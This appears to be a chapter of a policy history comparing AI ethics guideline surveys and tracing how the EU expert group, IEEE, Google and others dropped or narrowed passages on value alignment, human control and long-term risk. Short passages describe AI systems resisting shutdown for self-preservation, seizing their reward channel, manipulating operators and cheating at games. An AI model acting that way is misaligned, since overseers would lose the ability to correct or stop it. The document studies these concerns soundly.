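Jobin and colleagues attached 3,457 codes to their 84 documents, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. They let the codes emerge from the texts but drew on existing ethics literature to sort them into categories. They then merged the resulting 13 categories into 11. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68 and non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each. All four medical principles are among the 11. This partly reflects the researchers' background, since all three worked at a health ethics laboratory in Zurich and one of them, Effy Vayena, co-authored the AI4People paper.

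In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for a Council of Europe committee on AI, Ienca and Vayena (2020) applied the same 11 categories to a larger collection of 116 documents. They also had a computer search the texts for words belonging to each category, and one matching word was enough to count a document towards that category. Under such a rule, a paper on human extinction and a paper on office passwords both count towards non-maleficence if each contains the word "safety".

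The published version of Hagendorff's study covers 22 guidelines and 22 issues. The issues are more concrete than ethical principles, and include the protection of whistleblowers and the future of employment. Fjeld and colleagues' *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon were looking for disagreement between governments, experts and companies, so their *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* distinguished 49 principles in 40 documents from 2016 to 2019. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024), by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, is the largest of these surveys. It sorted 200 documents from 37 countries into 17 groups of principles and separately recorded whether each document dealt with short-term or long-term problems.

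| Survey | Documents | Value alignment | Human control | Arms races | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | No category; a means to beneficence | No category; freedom and autonomy in 34 | No category | No category |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | No category; a means to beneficence | No category; freedom and autonomy in 48 | No category | No category |
| Hagendorff | 22 | No category | 12, together with oversight and auditing | 8, together with dual use and the military | No category |
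| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | No theme; "promotion of human values" in 69% | 69% | No theme | No theme |
| Rudschies and colleagues | 40 | 23 | 28 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Shares a category with "human-centeredness" | No category; closest to freedom and autonomy | No category | 3 documents on long-term problems alone |

The figures for value alignment differ so much that they hardly seem to describe the same kind of document. Jobin and colleagues mention aligning AI with human values once, as a strategy for doing good, and cite two documents for it: the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and a set of principles from the city of Dubai. They don't cite the Asilomar principles there, although their sample included them and one of the principles is called Value Alignment. They cite OpenAI's charter, a document about AGI, on avoiding concentrations of power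 and conflicts of interest.

Rudschies and colleagues gave alignment its own code and found it in 92.9% of the documents from public bodies, 50% of those from companies and 28.6% of those from experts. Those percentages work out to 13 of 14, 6 of 12 and 4 of 14, or 23 of 40 documents overall. But their code covers any demand that AI be aligned with "human, societal and/or ethical values", which is mostly the weak sense of alignment. A ministry could make that demand without having considered what goals a machine might pursue on its own.

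The category in Corrêa and colleagues' survey has the same weakness, and they admit it. They describe "Human-Centeredness/Alignment" as a catch-all that often includes other things people value, such as privacy and freedom. One of their examples is IBM's advice to design AI around the norms and values "of your user group in mind". Another is a proposal to build technology for people's benefit, using data collected in ways they have agreed on. Neither has much to do with whether a capable system would resist correction. A total for this category therefore can't show how many documents dealt with value alignment as the Asilomar drafters understood it.

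Human control is a clearer case. It was common where it had its own category. Fjeld and colleagues found it in 69% of their documents, according to Corrêa and colleagues, and Rudschies and colleagues found it in 70% of theirs. Rudschies and colleagues coded autonomy separately and found it in only 35%. So the AI4People framework put human control under autonomy, an idea that was half as common. The codes that Jobin and colleagues list under freedom and autonomy include "consent", "choice" and "empowerment", but not "control" or "oversight". They list "reversibility", which an engineer might consider part of control, under justice, with "remedy" and "redress".

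A category can also be too broad. Hagendorff combined human oversight, control and auditing in one row of his table, and in the 2019 version the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter and a set of principles for accountable algorithms all have the same mark in that row. The mark doesn't show whether a document is concerned with, for example, checking last year's loan decisions for bias or a machine that won't switch off.

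Only Hagendorff's table has a category for arms races, which share a row with military AI and dual use (technology with both civilian and military uses). In the published version, eight of the 22 guidelines are marked in that row. In the 2019 table, the Asilomar list is marked there but AI4People is not. AI4People mentions the arms race in a single sentence, as an example of a harm, which would not have met Hagendorff's usual threshold of a paragraph. AI4People had thus reduced a principle to an example, and Hagendorff's survey, which treated that synthesis as one more guideline, did not record it there. Schiff and colleagues also recorded minor mentions, so they might have included it.

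None of the surveys has a category for catastrophic risk as a principle. Corrêa and colleagues came closest when they classified 200 documents by the time frame of their concerns. They found that 47% dealt with short-term problems and 52% with both short-term and long-term ones. Only three documents, or 1.5%, dealt mainly with the long term, which includes misaligned AGI and existential risk. Corrêa and colleagues comment on how little attention these impacts receive, but the 1.5% is a poor measure of that because it leaves out documents that discuss extinction alongside short-term problems such as privacy. Adding the 52% wouldn't fix this, because that group also includes documents about job losses, environmental damage and the need to update school systems, which may not mention catastrophic risk at all.

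Hagendorff changed his mind about how much it mattered that the guidelines left out AGI. In 2019 he called the absence of malevolent AGI and existential threats their most striking omission. In the version published in 2020, he separated omissions that had no good reason, such as the neglect of AI's hidden social and ecological costs, from those that authors could justify. He considered the omission of AGI justifiable because the technology was purely speculative. He added that guidelines could still discuss AGI when considering whether to prohibit certain kinds of research, since a significant part of the AI community thought it likely.

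### Rare ideas or uncounted ones?

Researchers don't deserve blame for leaving things out of a summary. A common core includes only what the documents share, and a list of all 49 principles that Rudschies and colleagues distinguished wouldn't show what most institutions accept. When people kept asking why sustainability did not feature more prominently in their results, Fjeld and colleagues replied that they cared about the environment but had not found enough related material for it to "rise to the level of a theme". On this view, a demand that appears in a handful of documents doesn't belong in the core, however important it may be, and anyone who thinks it matters should argue for it directly instead of objecting to the count.

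Rudschies and colleagues object that counting makes an idea's place in the core depend on who wrote the most documents. None of the 12 company documents in their sample singles out freedom as a principle, while about two-thirds of those from governments and experts do. The company documents lower the overall figure to 47.5%, just short of a majority. Rudschies and colleagues also point out that the earlier syntheses described a convergence but arrived at different cores, with only justice or fairness appearing in all of them. Different samples explain part of this, but the researchers often read the same well-known documents, which suggests that the categories they used explain much of the rest.

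Double counting adds to the difficulty. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed include the AI4People paper and all six lists it merged, so the same principles enter the total once in their original form and again in medical vocabulary. One document among 84 can't shift the results far, but it slightly biases them towards the framework the researchers were already inclined to use.

The strongest evidence against the defence from rarity is that other rare ideas got categories. Jobin and colleagues gave solidarity its own category although they found it in only six documents, and sustainability had one with 14. They then drew attention to how neglected both were and called for more work on them. So an idea could have a category without being common, as long as ethicists already recognised it. When a rare idea has a category, readers can see how few documents mention it and ask why,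 which they can't do for an idea without one.

Under Corrêa and colleagues' stated rule, a principle missing from their initial list got its own category only if it appeared more than ten times and could not fit into an existing category without changing that category's definition. An idea that fits tolerably well elsewhere therefore never gets its own category, no matter how many documents contain it. Human control fits tolerably well under autonomy, and most ideas fit tolerably well under "do no harm", so that category is a poor guide to which ideas the documents contain.

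The charge that coding hides ideas is therefore right about human control. When researchers looked for it, they found it in roughly seven documents in ten, yet two of the most influential schemes did not list it. The charge is half right about value alignment. Rudschies and colleagues found the weak sense of the idea in a majority of the documents they examined, so rarity does not justify its omission from other syntheses. Even Rudschies and colleagues give it only a few sentences, and neither of their tables has a row for it. Nobody counted the strong sense, but it was probably rare, because so many of the documents were about products and public services.

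The defenders of a common core have the better case on arms races. Only eight of the 22 guidelines were counted as covering the topic, and some of those discuss military or dual-use technology but not a race. Catastrophic risk was probably even rarer as a separate principle, though the only figures are too crude to settle it. Leaving both out of a consensus was accurate, but it would have been more accurate to report them as minority views, as the same researchers did for solidarity.

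These figures mainly describe the first wave of lists. Nearly two-thirds of the documents in Corrêa and colleagues' survey date from 2017 to 2019, and the other surveys stop in 2019 or soon after, so the figures don't cover changes after 2023.

The categories mattered outside universities because officials used the results as advice. In their report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena drew five priority areas for binding rules from the agreement on transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. They also warned governments not to write laws that neglected the same ideas as the voluntary guidelines, naming sustainability, dignity and solidarity, each of which already had a category.

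## Why did the European Union's guidelines lose their passage on long-term risks?

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) published a draft that December and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The draft had a passage on long-term risks, including the risk that a self-improving machine would lose its alignment with human values, but the final version left out most of that passage.

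Outsiders can rarely study a removal this closely. The group published both versions, and several people who took part in the work have described the dispute. But their accounts conflict, and some of these people also confuse the loss of the passage on long-term risks with the separate loss of a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out.

### The draft and the final text

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted AI4People's five principles, which do not include value alignment. It also added a section on "critical concerns", for uses of AI that might conflict with the principles. The section covers identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the mass scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and, finally, "potential longer-term concerns".

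That last part, section 5.5, opens by warning that it had "proven to be highly controversial" among the group's members. The experts wrote that all existing AI was specialised and needed people to specify its targets, and that any long-term concern was speculative by nature. But some scenarios might be very unlikely and still do very great harm, so they recommended monitoring them and spending money to reduce the uncertainty. They gave three examples: conscious machines, "artificial moral agents" that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

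The reasons for concern are in the footnotes. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, and artificial moral agents might make it harder to keep humans responsible. According to footnote 20, a self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that each new generation of the system kept the goals of the one before. This is value alignment in the strong sense, and even careful designers could fail to meet the Asilomar principle in this way. The experts added that the problem did not affect current systems, but that research in this area should respect safety conditions and "the ethics of risk".

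The final guidelines still have a short paragraph near the end that recommends regularly assessing longer-term concerns because their impact could be high. The paragraph no longer gives examples. AGI, superintelligence, artificial consciousness and moral agents appear only in a footnote, which says that some people consider them examples of such concerns and many others think them unrealistic. The explanation of how a machine could lose its alignment is gone, so readers don't learn what worries some people about AGI.

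The word "alignment" survived elsewhere in the guidelines. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, quotes the final text's requirement that AI systems be ethical, "ensuring alignment with ethical norms". This is alignment in the weak sense, which a properly working spam filter could satisfy.

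Unlike the passage on long-term risks, most of the passage on autonomous weapons stayed in the final text. In the draft, the experts warned of an "uncontrollable arms race on a historically unprecedented level" and of military situations in which people give up nearly all control. They supported a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 calling for a common, legally binding position. They also remarked that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by "saving selectively children". The final text keeps the warning and the support for Parliament but drops this remark, which makes the group's position slightly firmer. The other demand, that developers not cut corners on safety to finish first, is in neither version. The draft's comments on competition were mostly that ethics could help Europe compete.

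| Idea | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment, strong sense | A footnote on how self-improving AGI could lose it | Nothing | Removed |
| Long-term risk | A paragraph with three examples, each explained | A shorter paragraph, with disputed examples in a footnote | Narrowed |
| Human control | A requirement for human oversight | A requirement for "human agency and oversight" | Narrowed in both |
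| Arms race in autonomous weapons | A warning, with support for Parliament's resolution | The same | Kept |
| Race to develop AI | Nothing | Nothing | Absent from both |

The Commission dropped the subject of weapons ten months later. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an April 2020 article in Tagesspiegel Background, two of the group's ethicists, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission's White Paper on AI completely ignored autonomous weapons. They asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence. A more mundane explanation is that defence is mainly the responsibility of the EU's member states, which the Commission is more likely to take into account than an expert group is.

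### Nine months of work

The AI HLEG first met on 28 June 2018. It had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it, and it also had to prepare a second report, on policy and investment. Smuha counts nine meetings before the group adopted the guidelines, the last on 18 and 19 March 2019. She also reports that the timetable drew heavy criticism, not least from the experts.

The public had six weeks, including Christmas, to respond to the draft. The consultation drew more than 500 comments by the time it closed on 1 February, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). A timeline in slides that Metzinger presented at the European Parliament in March 2019 shows that the group hoped to agree in principle on its first two chapters by 14 February, which left 13 days to consider the comments. According to the European Commission's *Comments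 from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines*, several churches objected to the timing and length of the consultation. The German Protestant church also cautioned against using ethics for economic ends.

In the draft, the experts had specifically asked for comments on the long-term concerns. Smuha calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a subject on which the comments contradicted one another, and says that the comments mirrored the division inside the group. Commenters also disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative about AI and others too optimistic.

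The members argued about AGI and moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. According to Smuha, most of them agreed that it was important to assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents counted as such risks. The final text fits this account, since it makes the general point in a paragraph and leaves the disputed examples to a footnote.

### The red lines

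Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, is the main public critic of the result. Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for their news report *No red lines*. They write that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines. The two held workshops and proposed several, including ones against citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the entire document.

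Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the same reporters that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure of this. Bonefeld-Dahl ran Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She declined to comment. Two members of the group made the same accusation on the record. Both had lost the argument, which is a reason for some caution, but their accounts are still better evidence of lobbying than outsiders usually get.

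A comparison of the texts partly supports the accusation. The section in the December draft already had the heading "critical concerns", so at least some of the softening happened before the public saw anything. Elsewhere, the draft still had one sentence that amounted to a red line, though it wasn't labeled as one: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final text has no such sentence and treats scoring as a concern.

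In his slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger wrote that no non-negotiable red lines were left. That is nearly right, though Smuha points out that the final guidelines describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and state that a system should not go ahead in its planned form if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger mentioned this clause in the same slides. But a red line specifies in advance what is forbidden, while the clause leaves developers to decide for themselves whether an acceptable trade-off exists, so a company that sells face recognition would prefer the clause.

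Some companies and their associations said openly what they wanted. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, supported the guidelines in its consultation response and asked the group to add strong principles of proportionality and attention to risk. This is a normal request from an industry, but proportionality is hard to reconcile with absolute prohibitions.

### Was it ethics washing?

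Metzinger calls what happened "ethics washing", a term Wagner had already used in 2018 in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger's slides define it as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The longer the debate lasts, the longer companies can operate without binding rules. He applied the charge to the guidelines in the week they came out, in the op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In extracts from it on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he describes the idea of trustworthy AI as a way to develop future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He also calls the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, though he says they were a compromise he was not proud of.

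Industry was well represented in the group. According to Metzinger's slides, it had 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers. Klöver and Fanta count lobby associations with the companies and get 26, exactly half the group. Molavi (2019) also questioned the group's diversity in a law journal and argued that AI needed effective red lines.

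Smuha rejects most of the charge. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so she thinks anyone who disliked that should have complained to the Commission, not the experts. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that the Commission had never promised to hold off on new ones. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same experts recommended exploring binding rules for the "critical concerns". The EU later passed its AI Act, which includes a legal duty of human oversight, so if the companies aimed to prevent regulation altogether, they failed.

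Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time. Writing ethics guidelines therefore delayed work on regulation, at least for some months, though a tight deadline could have caused the delay without anyone planning it.

The charge may be persuasive about red lines, but it doesn't explain the loss of the long-term passage well. A ban on disguised AI systems or on face recognition would have cost companies money almost at once, whereas a footnote about machines that did not exist would have cost them nothing and might even have drawn attention away from products already on sale. Another possible motive was to protect public trust in AI. The experts wrote in the draft that they wanted to build trust so that people would take up AI, and a warning that machines might abandon human values could have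 undermined that trust. But nobody has produced evidence that companies lobbied against the long-term passage in particular.

Metzinger did not separate the two losses in his op-ed. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes him as writing that the normative substance on "long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies has been destroyed". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk, had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines towards the end of the process, but none of it got into the final version. He agreed with Metzinger's complaint that industry uses ethical debates to buy time, but did not claim to know who had removed their text.

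### Who objected to the long-term passage?

Klöver and Fanta give the only specific explanation. They report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, rather than a company, threatened to withdraw from the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Their article does not name a source for this, and it quotes neither Dignum nor Floridi on the subject. The claim remains unconfirmed and may come from people on the other side of the argument, since the reporters had interviewed Metzinger and other members.

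It is at least consistent with Floridi's earlier writing. In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. He and Dignum had also co-written the AI4People paper, which warned about misplaced fear of AI. Someone with those views could sincerely think that a paragraph on self-improving AGI weakened a practical document, without any prompting from industry, though none of this shows that he threatened to leave.

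Smuha's account supports the view that the experts themselves were divided. She writes that on the most controversial subjects, including AGI, the divisions between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She had worked closely with all sides and had no obvious reason to favour either view of AGI, although as the group's coordinator she did have a reason to present its work as fair. The dispute also does not seem to have been simply between industry and ethicists, because at least one member with business interests, Jaan Tallinn, probably disagreed with the industry side. Tallinn was a sponsor of the Asilomar conference and was listed in the group with his investment company.

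The experts may have hurt the passage's chances by grouping loss of alignment with artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents. Artificial consciousness was a particular interest of Metzinger's, and his slides list it among the issues that the group had left unsolved. But a machine could pursue the wrong goals without feeling anything, and an engineer who had seen a program cheat at a computer game might take that possibility seriously while dismissing suffering software as science fiction. Klöver and Fanta's summary of the passage describes machines that become independent and develop consciousness or morality, and doesn't mention alignment. If sympathetic journalists read the passage that way, the experts' sceptical colleagues probably did too.

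A separate paragraph on alignment might not have survived, because footnote 20 concerns self-improving AGI, which the sceptics thought unrealistic. But the experts could have made a more modest case based on the systems of 2018, some of which already pursued goals that their designers had not intended. They came close to making this case in the draft's section on human oversight, which required AI systems to "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Getting a system to keep doing what its makers want when they correct it less often is an alignment problem, and it does not depend on AGI.

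### What the consensus rule did

The group's rules of procedure called for adopting the guidelines by consensus, or by a vote if members could not reach one. Anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. According to Smuha, nobody did, although the first page of the guidelines states that not every member necessarily agrees with every statement.

Smuha presents the rule as a safeguard because it stopped any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others, which mattered when industry held half the seats. But the rule also let a few members block a sentence that the others wanted. If a few industry members would not accept the words "red lines", or a few academics would not sign a warning about AGI, the rest had to give way or lose the consensus.

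Metzinger could also have refused to sign a text without red lines or long-term risks. He signed, presumably because he thought the remainder worth having. If the report about Dignum and Floridi is accurate, they were ready to give up the document over this passage and he was not, which gave them an advantage in a committee that wanted everybody's signature. Deletion is also the easiest concession to make, because all 52 members have to defend a sentence that stays in, while few readers will ask them about one that is missing.

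The consensus rule may not have decided the outcome, though. In the final footnote, "some" regard AGI as a long-term concern and "many others" do not. If that wording reflects how the group was split, the supporters were a minority and would also have lost a vote. In that case, the wish for consensus may be why they got a footnote at all. A majority that didn't need Metzinger's signature could have deleted the whole subject and left him to write a dissent that hardly anyone would have read.

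At Asilomar, clauses on alignment and self-improving machines had passed under a rule almost as strict. But the Commission had chosen its experts to balance sectors, countries, ages and sexes, rather than for their interest in such questions. They were also writing instructions for companies, and it is harder to agree on what a company should do about AGI than to agree that AGI calls for caution.

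### Advice from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was the outside organisation most likely to defend the long-term passage. Two of its researchers, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, sent the group advice, published in February as *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019). They praised the draft as an important step forward but did not mention AGI or section 5.5, although the experts had asked for comments on that section.

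Most of their advice came from a 2018 report about how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI within five years. They recommended mathematical proofs that software works as intended, protection for whistleblowers, monitoring of hardware and other inputs to AI, and "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also wanted more "nuanced" public narratives about AI, and criticised the familiar stories of a "robot apocalypse" and of automation that brings only benefits.

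The group may have taken some of this advice. The final guidelines recommend red teams and call for the protection of whistleblowers, but the experts received more than 500 comments and could have got either idea from somebody else. The draft listed robustness and safety as two requirements. Avin and Belfield suggested keeping them separate because each has its own field of study, but the final text merges them into a single requirement, "technical robustness and safety".

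Avin and Belfield did not explain why they left AGI out. They may have thought practical advice on security was more likely to be adopted, or they may simply have written about the subject of their recent report. The omission meant that members who wanted to keep section 5.5 had nothing to quote from the submission. It is weak evidence that Avin and Belfield saw long-term risks as unimportant, since the submission came from a centre for the study of existential risk.

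### The same people on several committees

A fairly small circle of people wrote Europe's best-known AI principles. A footnote in the AI HLEG's draft names the AI4People paper's 13 authors, four of whom were members of the expert group: Floridi, Dignum, Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi. Chatila also chaired the IEEE's ethics initiative, and Dignum and Rossi served on its executive committee. Rossi and Tallinn also linked the group to the Asilomar conference.

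This overlap affected the vocabulary of the guidelines. The AI HLEG acknowledged in the draft that its five principles came from AI4People, and it borrowed the unusual word "explicability" from the same paper. The two documents are therefore not independent evidence that experts converge on these principles. If Floridi and Dignum did threaten to leave, the threat carried extra weight because the first chapter of the draft was based on work they had co-authored.

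The overlap is much weaker evidence that a circle of like-minded people kept value alignment out. Four members out of 52 cannot control a group that works by consensus, even if they can block a sentence. The draft, which contained the footnote on alignment, relied more heavily on AI4People than the final text does. AI4People's members could not even protect their own list of five principles, because the group dropped beneficence. Smuha lists beneficence and AGI among the most disputed subjects.

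The people who sat on several committees did not all want the same thing, either. Rossi, for example, had wanted a broader principle on value alignment than the Asilomar one. There is no record of how she or Tallinn argued in the expert group. A list of names can show that someone knew about an idea and could have proposed it, but showing what they did would require minutes or testimony, and there is neither for most of the 52 members.

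In May 2019 the OECD adopted its own AI principles, which also use the term "trustworthy AI". Smuha writes that the spread of the EU group's concepts confirms the soundness of its framework. But she also reports that several of the group's members, and the Commission, had taken part in the OECD's expert group. Because of this overlap, the OECD's principles are weak evidence that the framework is sound, or that a second set of experts had independently considered value alignment and found it unnecessary.

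## What did engineers' bodies and companies keep, drop or never adopt?

In 2019, the year the EU's experts cut most of their passage on long-term risks, the engineers' association IEEE published the first edition of its guidance on AI. This edition left out two chapters that had appeared in both earlier versions, one on the safety of AGI and superintelligence and the other on autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI have each published two sets of principles, several years apart, and changed what they promised.

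### The IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

The IEEE has more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries and writes technical standards for engineers. More than a hundred experts wrote its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft for public discussion, with each committee writing a chapter. The draft made "candidate recommendations", some of which the IEEE expected to turn into formal standards.

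Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee on AGI. Their chapter is seven pages long but far more specific than the Asilomar principles, which came out a month later.

The committee argued that small defects matter more as systems become more capable. A system with a badly specified objective might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, or take dangerous actions while it is still learning. The committee also cited Bostrom's argument about self-preservation, and therefore asked research teams to make their systems corrigible. Operators can shut down or modify a corrigible system, and it helps them or at least does not resist. Corrigibility is human control in the strong sense, and it would have been an obvious candidate for the control measures that Asilomar's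 principle 22 leaves unspecified.

The committee also wanted teams to think about safety from the start, because adding it later may be very hard. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. This saved memory but left programs open to a kind of attack that is still among the most common. In the chapter, a system is "safe by design" if it would need no extra precautions when everything goes to plan. A system does not qualify if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because its makers have restricted what it can do. The committee still wanted teams to use restrictions and monitoring, but as a fallback.

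The committee also recommended that institutions set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance what would trigger a special review. Its suggested triggers were rapid self-improvement, a failure of corrigibility, and performance far above expectations.

These recommendations partly conflict, and the chapter doesn't resolve the conflict. The committee wanted AI to produce good outcomes regardless of its operators' morals, but a corrigible system lets its operators modify it, and a dictator's engineers could do so as easily as anyone else's.

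The chapter is weaker on races. The committee asked researchers to share safety work across company and national boundaries, and asked institutions to let them raise the alarm about their own lab without fear of retribution. Both measures would make it harder to cut corners, but neither is a demand that rivals stop racing, so the chapter keeps only a narrower version of this idea. The committee on weapons, which Peter Asaro chaired, asked technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society. Its members warn in their chapter's summary that autonomous weapons could proliferate, speed up the escalation of conflicts and set dangerous precedents. Those are good reasons to avoid an arms race, though the summary contains no call for states to avoid one.

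None of this was among the IEEE document's general principles, which in 2016 covered human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. Someone who read only those principles would have missed corrigibility even before the chapter disappeared.

### "Timing reasons"

The IEEE released a second version in December 2017 and invited comments. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces about 70 responses unedited, from Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and 16 groups of students at the University of Virginia, among others.

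Karen Rivoire, a personnel executive and one of the first to respond, told the IEEE that fearmongering does not work and asked for an end to the imagery of "men and robots taking over". Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, wanted independent checks because he had never seen an industry regulate itself successfully. Emil Vlad, an engineer who sent 18 comments, proposed that manufacturers keep their systems ethically neutral, like a knife, and let users load their own values as settings. Customers would then decide whose values to use, and little would remain of value alignment as the AGI committee understood it. Vlad also doubted that managers worried about schedule and cost would follow one of the recommendations. He blamed market pressure and thought the law should make companies pay for accidents, which is close to the reasoning behind Asilomar's principle on corner-cutting. None of the three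 asked the IEEE to drop the chapter on AGI, but three of 70 responses are too few to show what respondents as a whole wanted.

The 2019 first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has 11 chapters. In the acknowledgements, the IEEE thanks three committees whose chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (which includes virtual reality) it could not include "for timing reasons". It said the chapters "could" appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once reviewed and accepted. It is uncertain whether the IEEE ever published the revised AGI chapter.

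The AGI chapter was dropped, possibly for the "timing reasons" given in the acknowledgements. The third missing chapter supports that explanation, because its subject, virtual-reality headsets, was unlikely to be controversial. Mallah also sat on the initiative's executive committee, so the AGI chapter had a defender in the leadership. On the other hand, the chapter had already appeared twice, and an editor short of time could have reprinted the 2017 text. Disagreement could also have caused a delay, since reviewers take longer over a chapter they dispute. But the acknowledgements mention no dispute, and without minutes or testimony, "timing reasons" remains the best explanation available.

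The first edition still has a chapter on embedding values in machines, from a committee that Francesca Rossi led with the psychologist Bertram Malle. Its premise is that a machine working among people should follow the norms of their community. Designers first identify those norms, which vary with the place and the task. The 2016 version adds two steps, in which designers build the norms into the machine and then check whether its norms are compatible with people's. A robot that carries medicines around a hospital, for example, would have to keep patients' details private and get out of the way in an emergency.

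The 2019 edition narrows value alignment to the norms of a particular community. This is a good answer to the people at Asilomar who asked whose values AI should match, because a researcher can go to a hospital ward, for example, and study its norms. It would be much less helpful for a superintelligence, whose community would be everybody.

In its summary on law, the IEEE also asks governments and industry to identify decisions they should never delegate, and to ensure "effective human control" over them. This resembles Asilomar's principle 16. But the IEEE left out the chapter that covered corrigibility.

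### The Partnership on AI and Microsoft

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to "advance public understanding" of AI and formulate best practices (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Members promise to uphold its eight *Tenets*, which contain none of the three ideas. The tenets call for AI that "operates within secure constraints", but not for people to be able to stop it. They also oppose uses that would violate international conventions, but this did little about autonomous weapons because no convention banned them.

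The eighth tenet favours "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers. Asilomar's fourth principle, published four months later, is almost identical. Asilomar also added a fifth principle against cutting corners on safety, presumably because its drafters thought researchers could be friendly and still race each other.

The Partnership did take an interest in alignment, though its tenets did not oblige members to pursue it. Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes a programme on safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport, in which AI should be "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people it affects. It also lists "containment" as a subject for best practice. The charter of the programme's working group, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), calls safety both an urgent short-term question and "a pressing longer-term question".

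Some of the people most worried about superintelligence welcomed the Partnership anyway. Bostrom called it encouraging that the industry was taking the initiative, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote in *Partnership on AI* (2016) that it "strongly welcomes" the Partnership. They may have cared more about having a forum that included DeepMind than about the wording of its tenets.

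Microsoft set up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts in 2017 and adopted six principles the next year: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. None of the six is about alignment, control or races, though accountability leaves room for some human control. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* does use the word "alignment" in explaining reliability, where it commits the company to developing systems in alignment with "their design ideas, values, and principles". This standard depends on the designers' intentions, so a system that did exactly what a careless designer intended would meet it.

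### Google's two lists

Google wrote its AI principles while employees were protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to assess drone footage. More than 4,000 had signed a letter against it, and Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and other leaders had been working on the principles since the backlash began.

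In the list Pichai announced in June 2018, Google pledged not to design or deploy weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. It would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. This is a narrower form of arms-race avoidance, because Google was withdrawing from one kind of competition without asking others to do the same. The list does not address AGI or a race to build it.

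The list covers human control in one sentence, under accountability: "Our AI technologies will be subject to appropriate human direction and control." The wording is broad enough to cover a system that might resist shutdown. But the list's examples are email, digital assistants and medical diagnosis, and the sentence before it is about feedback and appeals, so the list kept the principle of human control only in a loose sense.

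Google replaced the list on 4 February 2025, and its *AI Principles* now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google dropped the section on applications it would not pursue and changed "human direction and control" to "appropriate human oversight". It also added a weak form of alignment, since the oversight is meant to keep AI in line with "user goals", social responsibility, international law and human rights.

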